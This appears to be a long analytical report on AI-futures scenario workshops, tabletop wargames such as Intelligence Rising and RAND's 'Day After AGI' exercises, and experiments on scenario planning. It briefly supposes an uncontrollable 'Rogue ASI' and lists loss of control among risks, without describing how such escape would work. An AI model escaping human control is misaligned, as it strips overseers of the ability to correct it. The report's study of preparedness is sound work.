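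Nearly all of the 23 people who answered the feedback survey said the workshop was a good use of their time. They generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion, and the organisers suggest that a version with much more writing might work better. Lifland thought the event was useful mostly because it got people to do something they had already wanted to do.

The conditional question was part of the discussion, the half that participants valued less. They may have gained more from working out their own views than from learning where they disagreed with others, but a government official would probably want to know about the disagreements. Six participants agreed to share their scenarios, three of them anonymously. The organisers did not publish a tally of the conditional forecasts, so outsiders cannot see at which stages participants disagreed.

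Romeo Dean, another co-author of *AI 2027*, and a colleague reran the workshop for AISST, a student AI safety group. The students read and discussed for two hours, then spent four hours alternating between silent writing and small-group discussion. The organisers no longer asked participants for the probability of ASI and of doom by the end of each other's scenarios, and thought this improved the workshop. The workload may be one reason, since answering all three of the original questions at all five stages of two colleagues' scenarios would require 30 numbers.

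They also added forecasts of seven AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do, and concluded that three would have been enough in the time available. These forecasts are useful because anyone can check them a few months later. But two people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when ASI will arrive, and without the conditional questions they have no quick way to find out why.

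### Backcasting from a hopeful 2045

On 12 June 2024, RAND and the Long Run Institute tried backcasting with 12 people in Washington, asking them to work backwards from a desirable 2045. The participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists, executive branch staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Long Run Institute staff supplied historical case studies. In *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, Lempert, Welburn and colleagues (2025) write that asking what is most likely to happen can make people passive, whereas backcasting makes them ask what they want and how to get it.

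The organisers split the participants into two groups and gave each a different account of 2045:

- In Rising Choir, an AI tool collects the opinions of billions of people and turns them into decisions by direct democracy. Robots do more than 95 per cent of daily tasks, and the world economy has grown twentyfold.
- In The Singularis, people enhanced with AI live in harmony with people who are not, and everyone works ten hours a week.

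Each group imagined that it had written a best-selling book in 2045 about how the world got there, and a professional journalist interviewed its spokesperson about it. Over lunch the participants heard about industrial job losses, investment bubbles and the monopolies of the late nineteenth century, and then they revised their accounts.

The Singularis group found a path in which patients would ask for AI implants to treat chronic illness, regulators would approve them, and the treatments would gradually go beyond curing disease. The Rising Choir group instead spent much of the morning disputing its scenario. The scenario involved a twentyfold expansion in about 20 years, or roughly 16 per cent a year, and participants pointed out that new technology has not always raised productivity. AI had also not become AGI in the scenario, so it suited neither those who expect AGI soon nor those who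 expect AI to spread slowly.

Lempert and colleagues recognise part of this problem. RAND had earlier used backcasting with people who already shared the goal of ending traffic deaths in the United States. The AI group had not agreed on what a good future would be and had no time to do so, so the organisers had to supply one. A backcasting exercise hides disagreement about which outcomes are good if the organisers choose the goal. Lempert and colleagues recommend letting participants write their own scenarios next time, even if it takes a second day. The survey replies from Lifland's workshop also support this recommendation.

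By the end of the day, participants had called for antitrust policy that can keep up with AI, more technical expertise in government, flexible regulation and international cooperation. These are sensible ideas, but people could have reached them without either scenario.

The organisers noticed that discussion was broader in the afternoon than in the morning, and they attribute much of this to the historical case studies. The case studies may have helped, but participants had also spent the morning voicing their objections and had heard the other group's report, either of which could have had the same effect. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that they did not conduct a formal evaluation. They propose surveying participants before and after the event, analysing what they say, and comparing workshops with and without the case studies.

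### Assuming a capability instead of arguing about its date

On 26 March 2025 about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a day. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota (2026) fixed the year at 2030 and varied what AI could do by then. They note that choosing 2027 or 2035 would change only how likely each level of capability was. Someone who expects ASI in 2035 could therefore take part without conceding that it will arrive by 2030.

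The organisers combined five paths for AI capability with two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers, which gives 30 combinations. They chose five scenarios:

- AI Stall: capability barely improves, but adoption spreads.
- Precarious Precipice: AI is close to AGI, and nobody knows whether a breakthrough is near.
- Hypercompetition: several companies or states each control an ASI.
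- Hyperpower: one company or state controls the only ASI.
- Rogue ASI: nobody can control it.

The organisers left out a world with AGI but no ASI because they expected that running many copies of an AGI would produce ASI almost at once. People who expect a gradual takeoff reject that assumption, so the choice settled one of the main disagreements in advance. The organisers also favoured extreme scenarios because governments tend to neglect them. These choices did much to produce the organisers' main conclusion, that governments must prepare for AGI or ASI within five years. They also argue that even a 5 per cent chance would make it irresponsible not to prepare, but that argument does not depend on the workshop.

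The most revealing discussions came when two groups imagined different countries having the same capability. Participants who imagined the United States with the only ASI debated whether it would solve the world's problems or whether those problems persist for lack of political will. They also feared that a rival would launch a nuclear strike before the gap grew too wide. Participants who imagined China with the only ASI identified no benefits, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Several explained that the United States was Canada's ally. When asked what would happen if American politics changed, some could only suggest hoping to be on the United States' good side. These participants cared far more about who owned the ASI than about the technology itself, which an argument about dates would not have revealed.

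Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort the resulting policies into "no regrets" actions, which would help in most or all scenarios, and "necessary bets", which would prevent the worst outcome in a particular one. They suggest that governments may need to start on both as soon as possible. Some of the bets conflict. The list for AI Stall includes removing regulatory barriers to rapid adoption, while the list for Precarious Precipice includes international limits on how much of society AI automates. A government cannot fully pursue both, so it must eventually judge which future is more likely.

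Convergence Analysis' *Conference Report* describes a conference in Boston on 30 and 31 October 2024, where economists, AI policy experts and forecasters considered three levels of AI capability in 2030. The lowest was an improved version of existing systems, and the highest was AI that outperforms humans at all cognitive work. Participants set aside their own expectations to write about each level and draw diagrams of the economic effects. In separate exercises, they forecast what they actually expected in 2030.

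Participants' scenarios were far more disruptive than their forecasts. For the highest level of capability, they described unemployment of up to 40 per cent. Their actual forecasts for 2030 were 9 per cent fewer programmers, 6 per cent more doctors, a 2 per cent rise in global unemployment and a stable share of income going to workers. Either they thought the highest level was unlikely by 2030, or they expected its effects to take longer than their stories implied. Convergence Analysis emphasises the second explanation, slow adoption. Asking participants to estimate the likelihood of each of the three levels would have shown which explanation was right.

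Even so, it was worthwhile to have the same people do both exercises. The scenarios showed how much these economists thought AI could change if it became good enough, which the forecasts left out. Without the forecasts, though, the scenarios would have given the impression that the economists expected upheaval by 2030.

### Actions meant to suit more than one future

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, unions and civil society groups, ran a workshop in Washington on 29 and 30 July 2026 with the Windfall Trust, which works on AI's economic effects. About a third of the 46 participants came from industry. The organisers explained beforehand, in Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* (2026), that a concrete future would give people something better to discuss than "an abstract debate about probabilities". They offered two versions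 of 2030. In "Slow", AI progress slows and mostly affects knowledge work, and hours and earnings become less secure while unemployment figures look normal. In "Fast", AI improves more quickly than it does now, robotics also advances, and jobs disappear faster than new ones appear.

Participants worked backwards from both futures to identify what should start in 2026. They edited a starter list of proposals and then voted. According to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* (2026), American discussions favoured higher taxes on wealth generated by AI, more collective bargaining and broader unemployment insurance. Global discussions favoured open models trained on local data and worker protections in public procurement. The organisers treat the votes as an early sign of support, but their starter list must have influenced the votes.

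Participants disagreed about whether the speed of AI matters to policy. American participants generally gave priority to training in both the Slow and Fast futures. Global participants were more likely to think training suited the Slow future, and they leaned towards public investment and social protection in the Fast one. A minister deciding how much to spend on retraining would therefore need a view on AI's speed much more if the global participants are right than if the Americans are.

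Speed also affected policy design. American participants wanted to base universal services on Medicare and Social Security, because a Fast future might leave no time to create new programmes. Some groups proposed triggers, observable events agreed in advance that would automatically expand unemployment insurance. Others objected that governments have historically built such policies only after a crisis.

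Participants also disagreed about how likely the two futures were, so the format had not removed that argument. Many worried that their proposals were too small for the Fast future. This may be a weakness of looking for actions that suit both futures. A measure drastic enough for mass job losses looks excessive if AI is slowing down, so the search tends to produce modest measures.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) looked for "no-regrets" actions without using written scenarios. On 18 September 2025 it gathered about 80 people, including two members of Congress, at the US Capitol. The event was supported by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had called in 2023 for a pause in developing the most advanced AI. According to FAS's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), speakers' definitions of AGI included the work of millions of programmers limited only by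 computing power and a system that can "automate the process of automation". The speakers recommended watching for specific abilities, such as automating research, instead of waiting for a system that qualifies as AGI. This would help separate arguments about definitions from arguments about what AI can do.

Estimates of when AGI would arrive varied widely, and some participants warned against basing policy on any of them. FAS nonetheless reports broad agreement that uncertainty strengthens the case for early planning. Its six policy options include independent government testing of AI and a coordination centre modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. FAS notes that individual participants do not necessarily endorse them.

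Whether such actions carry no regrets depends on which views of AI are considered. The series ended with FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026), which describes three views: that AI is overhyped, that it is a powerful but normal technology, and that it is a step towards autonomous systems that humans may not control. FAS analyses global risks mainly from the second and third views. Someone who holds the first might well regret paying for a new AI coordination centre, since the money could have gone to policing fraudulent claims about AI.

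FAS also suggests questions for officials to ask about any proposal, including what evidence would support or challenge the risk behind it and whether that evidence would arrive in time to change course. These questions are practical when timelines are disputed, because officials can wait for evidence that will come early enough but otherwise have to decide while experts still disagree.

### Adding numbers to the scenarios

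Metaculus and FLI had already tried to combine scenarios with forecasts in 2023. About 20 professional forecasters and experts on AI and policy met for two days. They considered four futures for 2030 that differed in the speed of takeoff, the number of leading developers and cooperation between companies and countries. Participants listed and ranked developments that would push the world towards each future, identified policies that might affect about 20 of them, and forecast the results. For instance, the median probability that more than ten developers would be at the forefront in 2030 was 51 or 68 per cent, depending on computer hardware policy.

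This design can show which disagreements matter, because there is little point in arguing over a policy that barely changes anyone's forecast. The published figures are much less informative, because Metaculus reported only medians and an average of just five or six people answered each question. Answers of 10, 20, 51, 90 and 95 per cent have the same median as answers of 49, 50, 51, 52 and 53 per cent, although the first set is much further apart. With so few people, one forecaster's change of mind could also account for the 17-point difference. Metaculus warned readers not to treat the figures as authoritative.

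One group wrote a story to go with its scenario, in which terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in 2026 and the scandal leads to an international pause. China stays at least five years behind throughout the story and accepts the treaty in return for access to chips. By 2025, DeepSeek's progress had undermined the assumption of a five-year gap. This matters to the policy because China has less reason to accept the offer if it is close behind.

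### What the feedback can show

Organisers have offered very different things as evidence that their workshops were useful.

| Workshop | Evidence of usefulness | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* | Nearly all of 23 survey replies called it a good use of time | Participants |
| Student rerun | "Very useful and enjoyable" | Organisers |
| RAND and Long Run Institute | Broader discussion after the history session | Organisers |
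| CIGI and Privy Council Office | Remarks in the closing session; several people said such a mix had met for the "first time" | Some participants, as reported by organisers |
| Boston conference | New research priorities and collaborations | Organisers |
| Partnership on AI and Windfall Trust | Votes on proposals, and unease about whether they were enough | Participants, but about the proposals |
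| FAS series | Six roundtables, six briefings and several hundred people reached | Organisers |
| Metaculus and FLI | "Some meaningful progress" | Organisers |

The survey from Lifland's workshop is the best evidence in the table, but it is weak. The organisers do not give the total attendance, so the response rate is unknown. The participants had chosen to attend and, by Lifland's account, already wanted to write about the future of AI. Sceptical civil servants sent by their managers might have rated the workshop very differently. Similarly, most of the RAND participants had some earlier connection with RAND or the Long Run Institute.

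Participants' preference for writing over discussion is more informative than their overall rating, because the same people judged both activities and general enthusiasm therefore doesn't explain the difference. The preference would help an organiser plan the next event, but it can't show that a day of scenario writing is better than a day spent reading forecasts or arguing without scenarios. Nobody made that comparison, which would require controlled trials.

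People can also enjoy a workshop that misleads them. The AI Futures Project warns that a detailed scenario can lead people to overrate its probability, and a survey about whether participants spent their time well would not detect this. A better survey would record their timelines, their reasons and the policy they would choose, both before and after the workshop. Each participant could also explain an opponent's view and have the opponent judge the explanation.

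Organisers sometimes describe a change of mind without measuring it. At the 2026 Ashby Workshops, a three-day event run by the American non-profit Fathom, participants responded to a scenario in which AI could replace every job by 2030. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) reports that they arrived with ideas about unemployment insurance and retraining and left asking what human participation in the economy is for. Fathom thinks this may be the exercise's most important result. However, it gives no figures for how many participants changed their minds, and the scenario encouraged the change because it left no jobs to retrain for.

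### Whether any workshop changed a policy

The Canadian exercise is the best test, because a central government department co-hosted it and security officials took part. Canada published a new AI strategy in June 2026, about 15 months after the exercise. The introduction to Network for Strategic Analysis' *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* (2026) calls the strategy "silent" on security and military matters. One contributor, Balkan Devlen of the Montreal Institute for Global Security, points out that the Privy Council Office had helped to run an exercise on such risks. Devlen thinks the strategy should have named loss of control, concentration of power, great-power war and catastrophic misuse, and given someone a mandate and a budget to deal with them.

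This suggests that the exercise did not visibly affect the main policy document. It may still have influenced classified planning or the national security strategy that Devlen was waiting for. Officials may also have taken the risks seriously but decided that an economic strategy was the wrong place to address them.

*Convergence 2024 Impact Review*, Convergence Analysis' review of its own work, credits the Boston conference, which cost $77,000, with new research priorities and collaborations between organisations. The organisation also claims to have influenced a proposed American reporting rule and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but it attributes those results to its separate research on registers of AI models, which proposed a specific policy. The conference instead produced diagrams, forecasts and more than 80 questions for further study, and its organisers concluded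 that concrete ideas for economic policy were still lacking.

FAS lists its briefings to policymakers but names no law, rule or budget that changed as a result. The US Department of Labor drew on Partnership on AI's 2023 guidelines when it wrote principles for employers and AI in 2024, but those guidelines came before the workshop. Partnership on AI planned to turn the July discussions into a set of recommendations by the end of 2026.

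## Repeated tabletop games and their after-action reports

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated game in which people play decision-makers in an unfolding scenario. Players have to act, and other players may mislead them, break an agreement or attack, whereas workshop participants mostly write about a future or judge someone else's account of it. Organisers often run the same game with many groups and then publish an after-action report, which describes what players did and recommended. Intelligence Rising, developed by a group of mostly British and American academics, and RAND's Infinite Potential are two long-running series about advanced AI.

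### Turning assumptions into rules

A game designer has to decide how fast AI improves, what speeds it up and what governments can do about it before anyone can work out the result of a move. In a game about the European computing centres, the designer might rule that a turn covers two years, that the centres take two turns to build, and that a company can reach AGI from the fourth turn onwards. A Europe team that starts building in the first turn will have its centres in time, while a team that waits until the third may not. If the designer moves AGI to the ninth turn, waiting does little harm. The designer's choice of turn would therefore determine the game's answer to whether Europe should hurry, even though the players would seem to have discovered it.

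Repeating a game helps to show which results come from luck or from one unusual player, but six runs are few for this purpose. If half of all possible groups would attack a rival, the chance that at least five out of six would do so is about 11 per cent. With 43 games, the chance of an equally lopsided result is less than one in ten thousand. But more runs don't correct a fault that every run shares. If the rules understate the harm war does to the side that starts it, for example, players will start too many wars however often they play.

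### A session of Intelligence Rising

Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge conceived Intelligence Rising after a three-person role-play in 2017. The first versions had almost no rules. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox had tested the game at more than 30 events, with between 3 and 70 participants, by the time they described it in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play* (2020). They added structure to make sessions more alike and to reduce the expertise the facilitator needed.

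A standard session has four to twelve players and takes about four hours, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. The players form teams, usually of two or three people. Two teams are states and two are technology companies. The slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, offer the US, China, Tencent and Alphabet. Each turn represents two years and goes roughly as follows:

1. Each team chooses up to two policy actions. These can be almost anything, such as a treaty, a subsidy or a cyberattack.
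2. Each team also decides which AI research to pursue.
3. Teams may keep either decision secret from the others. They all commit before they know what anyone else has chosen.
4. The facilitator resolves all the moves at once and describes how the world has changed. The outcome depends partly on each team's budget and on its scores for "hard", "soft" and "cyber" power.

The research choices follow a technology tree, a chart of which advances make others possible. In the online version, the tree has two lanes, one for language and modelling the world and one for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. At the fourth and highest level, research can produce what the designers call radically transformative AI (RTAI), which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. RTAI can be a single system that pursues goals or a broad collection of AI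 services. New applications create "concerns", harmful side effects that players can try to reduce. Each team has its own conditions for victory, and in some outcomes everybody loses.

The facilitator has a lot of power over how a game turns out. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators differed in how they ruled on attempts to nationalise a company and on whether an advanced AI system was safe. In one online game, the US team led a six-year effort to get the main players to stop most research into new AI capabilities, but companies that nobody was playing carried on. The Alphabet team then openly began work on AGI, China attacked Alphabet with cyberattacks and conventional weapons, and the US retaliated with nuclear weapons. Alphabet's move had surprised the facilitator, who thought afterwards that the company might plausibly have kept its work secret and that dice should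 have decided whether it did, a ruling that might have prevented the war.

Sessions often cover ten to fourteen years of game time, so one played in 2022 would end between 2032 and 2036. Gruetzemacher and colleagues deliberately sped up AI progress in the game. The rules therefore contain an AI timeline, although teams can shift it by doing more or less research. Someone who expects RTAI in 2060 can play, but cannot use the session to test a policy against 35 years of slow progress.

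### What three facilitators concluded from 43 games

The main evidence from the series is a 2025 paper by Gruetzemacher and colleagues in the journal *Futures*. It covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. The researchers questioned the game's three senior facilitators rather than surveying the players. Avin (20 games), James Fox (19) and Ross Gruetzemacher (15) sometimes ran games together.

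A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any of the games, led the questioning. He gave each facilitator a summary of their own post-game notes. Each facilitator then separately listed answers to three questions: what policymakers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours kept recurring, and how running the game had changed their own views. The three facilitators then grouped their answers and discussed them.

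Several patterns recurred:

- Companies raced one another. As Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) recounts, they stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally.
- In most games, AI companies advanced faster than governments could plan for the consequences. Governments usually reacted to problems instead of anticipating them, and their policies soon became outdated.
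- Governments that thought they were losing sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying RTAI.
- Players made international agreements, which then came under strain.
- Cybersecurity and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

The facilitators also concluded that AI can destabilise society well before RTAI exists, and that a few companies and the states that govern them have far more power over its development than anyone else.

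Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. The facilitators helped to design the game, ran it, supplied the reflections and wrote the paper. They also exchanged lessons throughout the period, so their agreement does not amount to three independent judgements. They filled in a record form after only 17 of the 43 games and wrote client reports for about a quarter. For many of the other games they relied on memory, which tends to favour the dramatic ones.

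The players were also unusual. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, and many people in that movement already worry about AI risk. Most of the rest were for universities, student groups, training courses and think tanks, and four were for AI companies. The published categories do not include governments, though three games fall under "other". In at least 25 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

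Players' own accounts would help to check the facilitators' impressions. CSER surveyed participants before and after sessions and promised to publish the results "shortly". The *Futures* paper also promised an evaluation by Lara Mani, who contributed to the game's design, and colleagues. That evaluation does not appear to have come out by December 2026, so there is no published measure of whether players changed their minds or learned why others disagreed with them.

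### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND designs its exercises around a crisis instead of a decade of competition. It developed the format, known as "The Day After…", for studies of nuclear proliferation. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a later version, about a conflict between Iran and the US, that RAND ran six times between January and June 1995. Revising the exercise as they went helped the organisers refine their ideas, but it makes the runs harder to compare, because a different result may come from a change to the exercise.

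The AI exercises last two hours. Players form a mock Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president on security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players discuss what the crisis means for the country, consider options that their staffs have supposedly prepared, and recommend a response. By October 2025, RAND had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios. RAND researcher Rich Girven puts the total at more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per two-hour exercise.

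Two hours is short for a game of this kind. Gruetzemacher told Axios that his team had spent a long time trying to shorten Intelligence Rising and that "it just doesn't work". Its players need several turns to see the results of their earlier moves. RAND gives that up so that busy officials can fit the game into a morning and organisers can repeat it often with different crises.

The best-documented result comes from six runs of the scenario described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Players first learn that China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company tells the government that it has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks for direct support.

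Players disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Players who expected a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. This belief also affected how seriously they took options that could help American developers but make a crisis with China more dangerous. The other main division was over whether falling behind China or unsafe AI was the worse threat. Players who worried most about China wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

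These disagreements matter to policy, and a list of AGI dates would not reveal them. An official who expects AGI in 2028 and one who expects it in 2045 may recommend the same response to the Chinese programme if both think the first country to build it will dominate the others. Two officials who both expect it in 2028 may recommend opposite responses because one thinks a rival could catch up within months. Pavel and colleagues had also left open whether the first country would dominate.

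Predd and colleagues report that players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether such an advantage exists. This would be useful but may be difficult. Tests can show what a system does today, but whether its owner will stay ahead depends on how fast rivals copy it, how much computing power they have and how the owner uses the system.

### What happens to the argument about dates

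RAND's exercises, like the Ottawa workshop, take the situation as given, so people with very different timelines can spend the two hours on how to respond to it.

The argument about time came back in another form in Two Moonshots, however, where players had to judge whether China could reach AGI within 12 months and whether the American company already had. Their recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended in turn on how they defined AGI. A player who defined it as a system that can rapidly improve itself might think the government had a few weeks to act, while one who defined it as software that does most office work might expect several years of adjustment. The players were disagreeing about takeoff and diffusion, two of the cruxes in the timelines debate, and the game made them say what they would do about it.

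This is an advantage of the format, as long as the organisers record which definition each recommendation relies on. A report that the group "favoured urgent action" would hide the differences between those definitions.

The format is less useful for deciding when to start preparing. If players conclude that the government needs a team able to verify a company's claim to have built AGI, somebody still has to decide whether to hire the team this year or in ten years. A small team may be cheap enough to hire at once. For something as expensive as the European computing centres, the choice depends on when AGI will arrive, and an exercise about the day after AGI cannot determine that.

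The exercises also leave out some views in the timelines debate. A player who thinks AGI is impossible, or too vague an idea to plan around, can go along with the scenario but cannot act on that view. In Two Moonshots, such a player can at least question the company's claim, which might be false.

### Economic crises and the problem of built-in results

RAND has since applied the platform to jobs and public order. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma et al., 2026) draws on 26 games that people from government, business and civil society played between April 2025 and May 2026. Some of these games are probably among the 52 that Girven counted, so adding the two totals would count them twice.

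The report's main conclusion is that economic and social disruption from AGI could outpace every tool the government now has. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets.

The games agree partly because RAND wrote the scenarios to model advanced AI causing profound economic disruption, and players who start from that premise will naturally talk about displaced workers. Their warnings are much better evidence about how weak the safety net is than about how likely mass job losses are. An official might reasonably conclude that unemployment insurance would fail under severe strain and still agree with the economists who expect AI to spread too slowly to cause that strain. The economists at the Boston conference likewise described far more disruption in their scenarios than in their forecasts.

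The form of RAND's reports may have a similar effect. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) turns the issues raised in a biological crisis into a list of capabilities the government should acquire and "playbooks" for using them. It proposes better biological surveillance, monitoring of how dangerous technology spreads, and stronger intelligence and counterintelligence. These may all be worth having, but reports in a series designed to identify missing capabilities will generally include some, and an official would need to know which ones the players thought were worth the cost.

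### The world, the rules or the people invited

A result that recurs in these games may reflect the world, the rules or the choice of players. The most prominent result of Intelligence Rising is that governments fall behind companies, and its designers say they built the game so that companies race ahead and create problems unless governments regulate or invest in foresight early on. They also limited each team to two policy actions per two-year turn, to reflect how little attention leaders can spare. A government can therefore take only about one major action a year, so even a team of very able ministers would look slow.

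The rule does not explain everything, though, because governments could have acted early and in most games did not do enough. This is some evidence of how the players behaved under pressure, although many of them were students and specialists playing politicians. It does not show how often real governments would make the same mistake.

The conditions for victory may also encourage races. After the online game that ended in nuclear war, a member of the US team observed that one side could win or everyone could lose, but the sides could not win together. The player had wanted to cooperate but ended up backing Alphabet's attempt to build AGI because that seemed better than letting China win. The player asked for a version that allowed a shared victory. If players raced as often in that version, there would be a much stronger case that races come from the situation rather than the victory conditions.

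Each of the main results suggests a similar test, in which organisers change one feature of the game and keep the rest.

| Recurring result | Feature that could produce it | A version that would test this |
|---|---|---|
| Companies outpace governments (Intelligence Rising) | Two policy actions per turn; problems pile up unless governments act early | Give governments more actions |
| Companies race (Intelligence Rising) | Teams win separately | Add a victory that all teams can share |
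| Governments want to verify claims about AI (Two Moonshots) | The crisis rests on two uncertain claims | Let everyone see a public demonstration |
| AGI displaces workers too fast for safety nets (RAND's economic games) | The scenario begins with severe disruption | Keep AI equally capable but slow its adoption |

Intelligence Rising may already contain part of such a test. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", which sets out ways to govern advanced AI much as the technology tree sets out research. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left the games that used it out of their analysis, which kept the 43 games they studied comparable. Comparing those 43 with the excluded games would help show whether governments fell behind because they lacked time or because the older rules gave them no policies to choose from. The comparison would be imperfect, since AI and the public debate about it also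 changed after 2023.

The designers of both series have replies to these criticisms. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that a game with only a few teams can produce plausible stories because a few companies and states hold most of the power over AI. They think adding more actors might make only a marginal difference, though they would still like to see a full-scale wargame with many more. They also think experienced players make the moves more realistic, and at least 39 of the 43 games included someone working or training in AI development or governance. Girven describes RAND's aim as "not prediction but preparedness", so in RAND's view an exercise can succeed even if its crisis never happens.

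The point about expertise is only partly convincing. Specialists know which moves are technically possible, but they may also share expectations about how the AI race will go, and will tend to act them out. The designers are not neutral about the race either. CSER lists three purposes for Intelligence Rising: making RTAI and its risks feel more plausible, teaching lessons from research on AI governance, and studying how players think. The first two interfere with the third, because players who have just been taught that races are dangerous can't provide independent evidence of whether they are. In 2025 Gruetzemacher told Axios that he hoped to put the game in front of Trump administration officials so that they would realise that some coordination on AI development was necessary. That is a reasonable use of a teaching game, but he had reached his conclusion before those officials played.

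The two series do support each other on one point. Players in both found governments poorly prepared to understand fast-moving AI, even though one game covers more than a decade, the other covers a single crisis, and their rules have little in common. This agreement is stronger evidence than another dozen runs of either game would be. It would be stronger still if the organisers had recruited players who doubt that AI will transform the world.

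### Exercises inside AI companies

AI companies run exercises too, but they have more to lose by publishing the results. The Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, October 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophe caused by AI. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water, and they expected the public and politicians to turn against the industry. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss "a range of potential scenarios" and denied treating any of them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

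As in RAND's exercises, the planners take the crisis as given and concentrate on the response. They assumed that Democrats would gain power in the midterm elections and quickly try to shut AI down, but that the economy's dependence on AI investment and the open models anyone can already download would make this difficult. Much of the work is educating members of Congress, because the companies want to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster.

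A government running the same exercise might first ask how to restore electricity or compensate victims, and it would also want to know which warnings a company had ignored. The companies may consider these questions too, but Curi describes no rules or results, so outsiders cannot tell how much the exercises deal with preventing a catastrophe rather than surviving the political reaction to it. Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months, a forecast that readers can check by October 2027.

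## Experiments on whether scenarios improve judgement

To test whether scenarios improve judgement, and not just whether participants like the exercise, researchers have to compare the forecasts or choices of people who used scenarios with those of similar people who did something else. Psychologists and management researchers have done this since at least the 1990s, mostly with students and on subjects such as sales, murder rates and freight. They have found that scenarios can make people less attached to one expected future, but can also make an unlikely story feel probable.

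### Confidence

Advocates often recommend scenarios to reduce overconfidence, but two early experiments seemed to contradict each other on whether they do. In Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), MBA students forecast quantities such as a profit margin or a market share, with a range around each forecast, and gave wider ranges after using scenarios. In Kuhn and Sniezek's *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996), 186 psychology undergraduates read one scenario, two or none, then forecast figures such as Chicago's murder rate over the next fifty years. Students who read any scenario were more confident than those who read none, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

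Schoemaker had no control group, so his students might have widened their ranges anyway. The experiments also differed in whether they measured the range of values people thought possible or how much people trusted their own forecasts. Someone who reads two AI scenarios might widen their range for AGI from 2028–2035 to 2027–2050 and also feel surer of the forecast because they have now studied the subject. The range matters more to a planner, because it determines which futures a plan has to work in.

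### What experts recommended

In the most realistic study, *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) ran three day-long workshops at American transport agencies. Executives, planners and other invited experts assessed real investments over a 30-year horizon. They filled in a questionnaire a few days before the workshop and were then randomly assigned to one of three or four scenarios. Each group spent the morning on its own scenario and heard the other groups' conclusions after lunch. The experts answered the same questionnaire after the morning session and again at the end of the day.

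In a workshop at an ocean port, experts assessed 15 investments and changed 69.5 per cent of their 285 judgements by the end of the day. Their average confidence barely moved, from 0.811 to 0.814, so measuring confidence alone would have missed these changes.

The morning session, in which each group worked with a single scenario, shifted experts' judgements towards that scenario. When experts changed their minds about an investment that their group considered useful in its scenario, 63 per cent of the changes were favourable, compared with 47 per cent of all changes. For investments that the group considered wasteful, 69 per cent of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53 per cent of all changes.

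At a federal agency, 27 experts chose how firmly to commit money to each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. After they considered several scenarios, the share of answers favouring the least flexible option, paying for specific projects, fell from 65 to 50 per cent. The share favouring a more flexible option rose from 12 to 23 per cent. If negotiators changed their minds in a similar way about the European computing centres, they would set money aside for computing now and decide later which centres to build.

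Phadnis and colleagues could not have a control group because the agencies needed every expert's advice. Some people will answer a seven-point question differently a few days later regardless of what happens in between, and without a control group there is no way to tell how many of the changes were of this kind. The experts' own votes also determined which investments counted as useful, so part of the shift towards the scenario may come from people staying consistent with a vote they had just cast. The result on flexibility rests on 351 answers from only 27 people, and the statistical test treated those answers as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

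In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) compared scenario planning with traditional planning tools in an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. It also improved decision quality more than the traditional tools did, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated this quality themselves. That makes the measure little better than a satisfaction survey. The framing result is stronger because researchers can observe whether wording changes people's choices.

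### Accuracy

None of these experiments shows whether scenarios make forecasts more accurate. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) tested this in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* with 68 business students, who forecast next week's demand for six phones and tablets from 20 weeks of sales. One randomly chosen group saw only the sales figures. The other two also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product, mild for one group and strong for the other.

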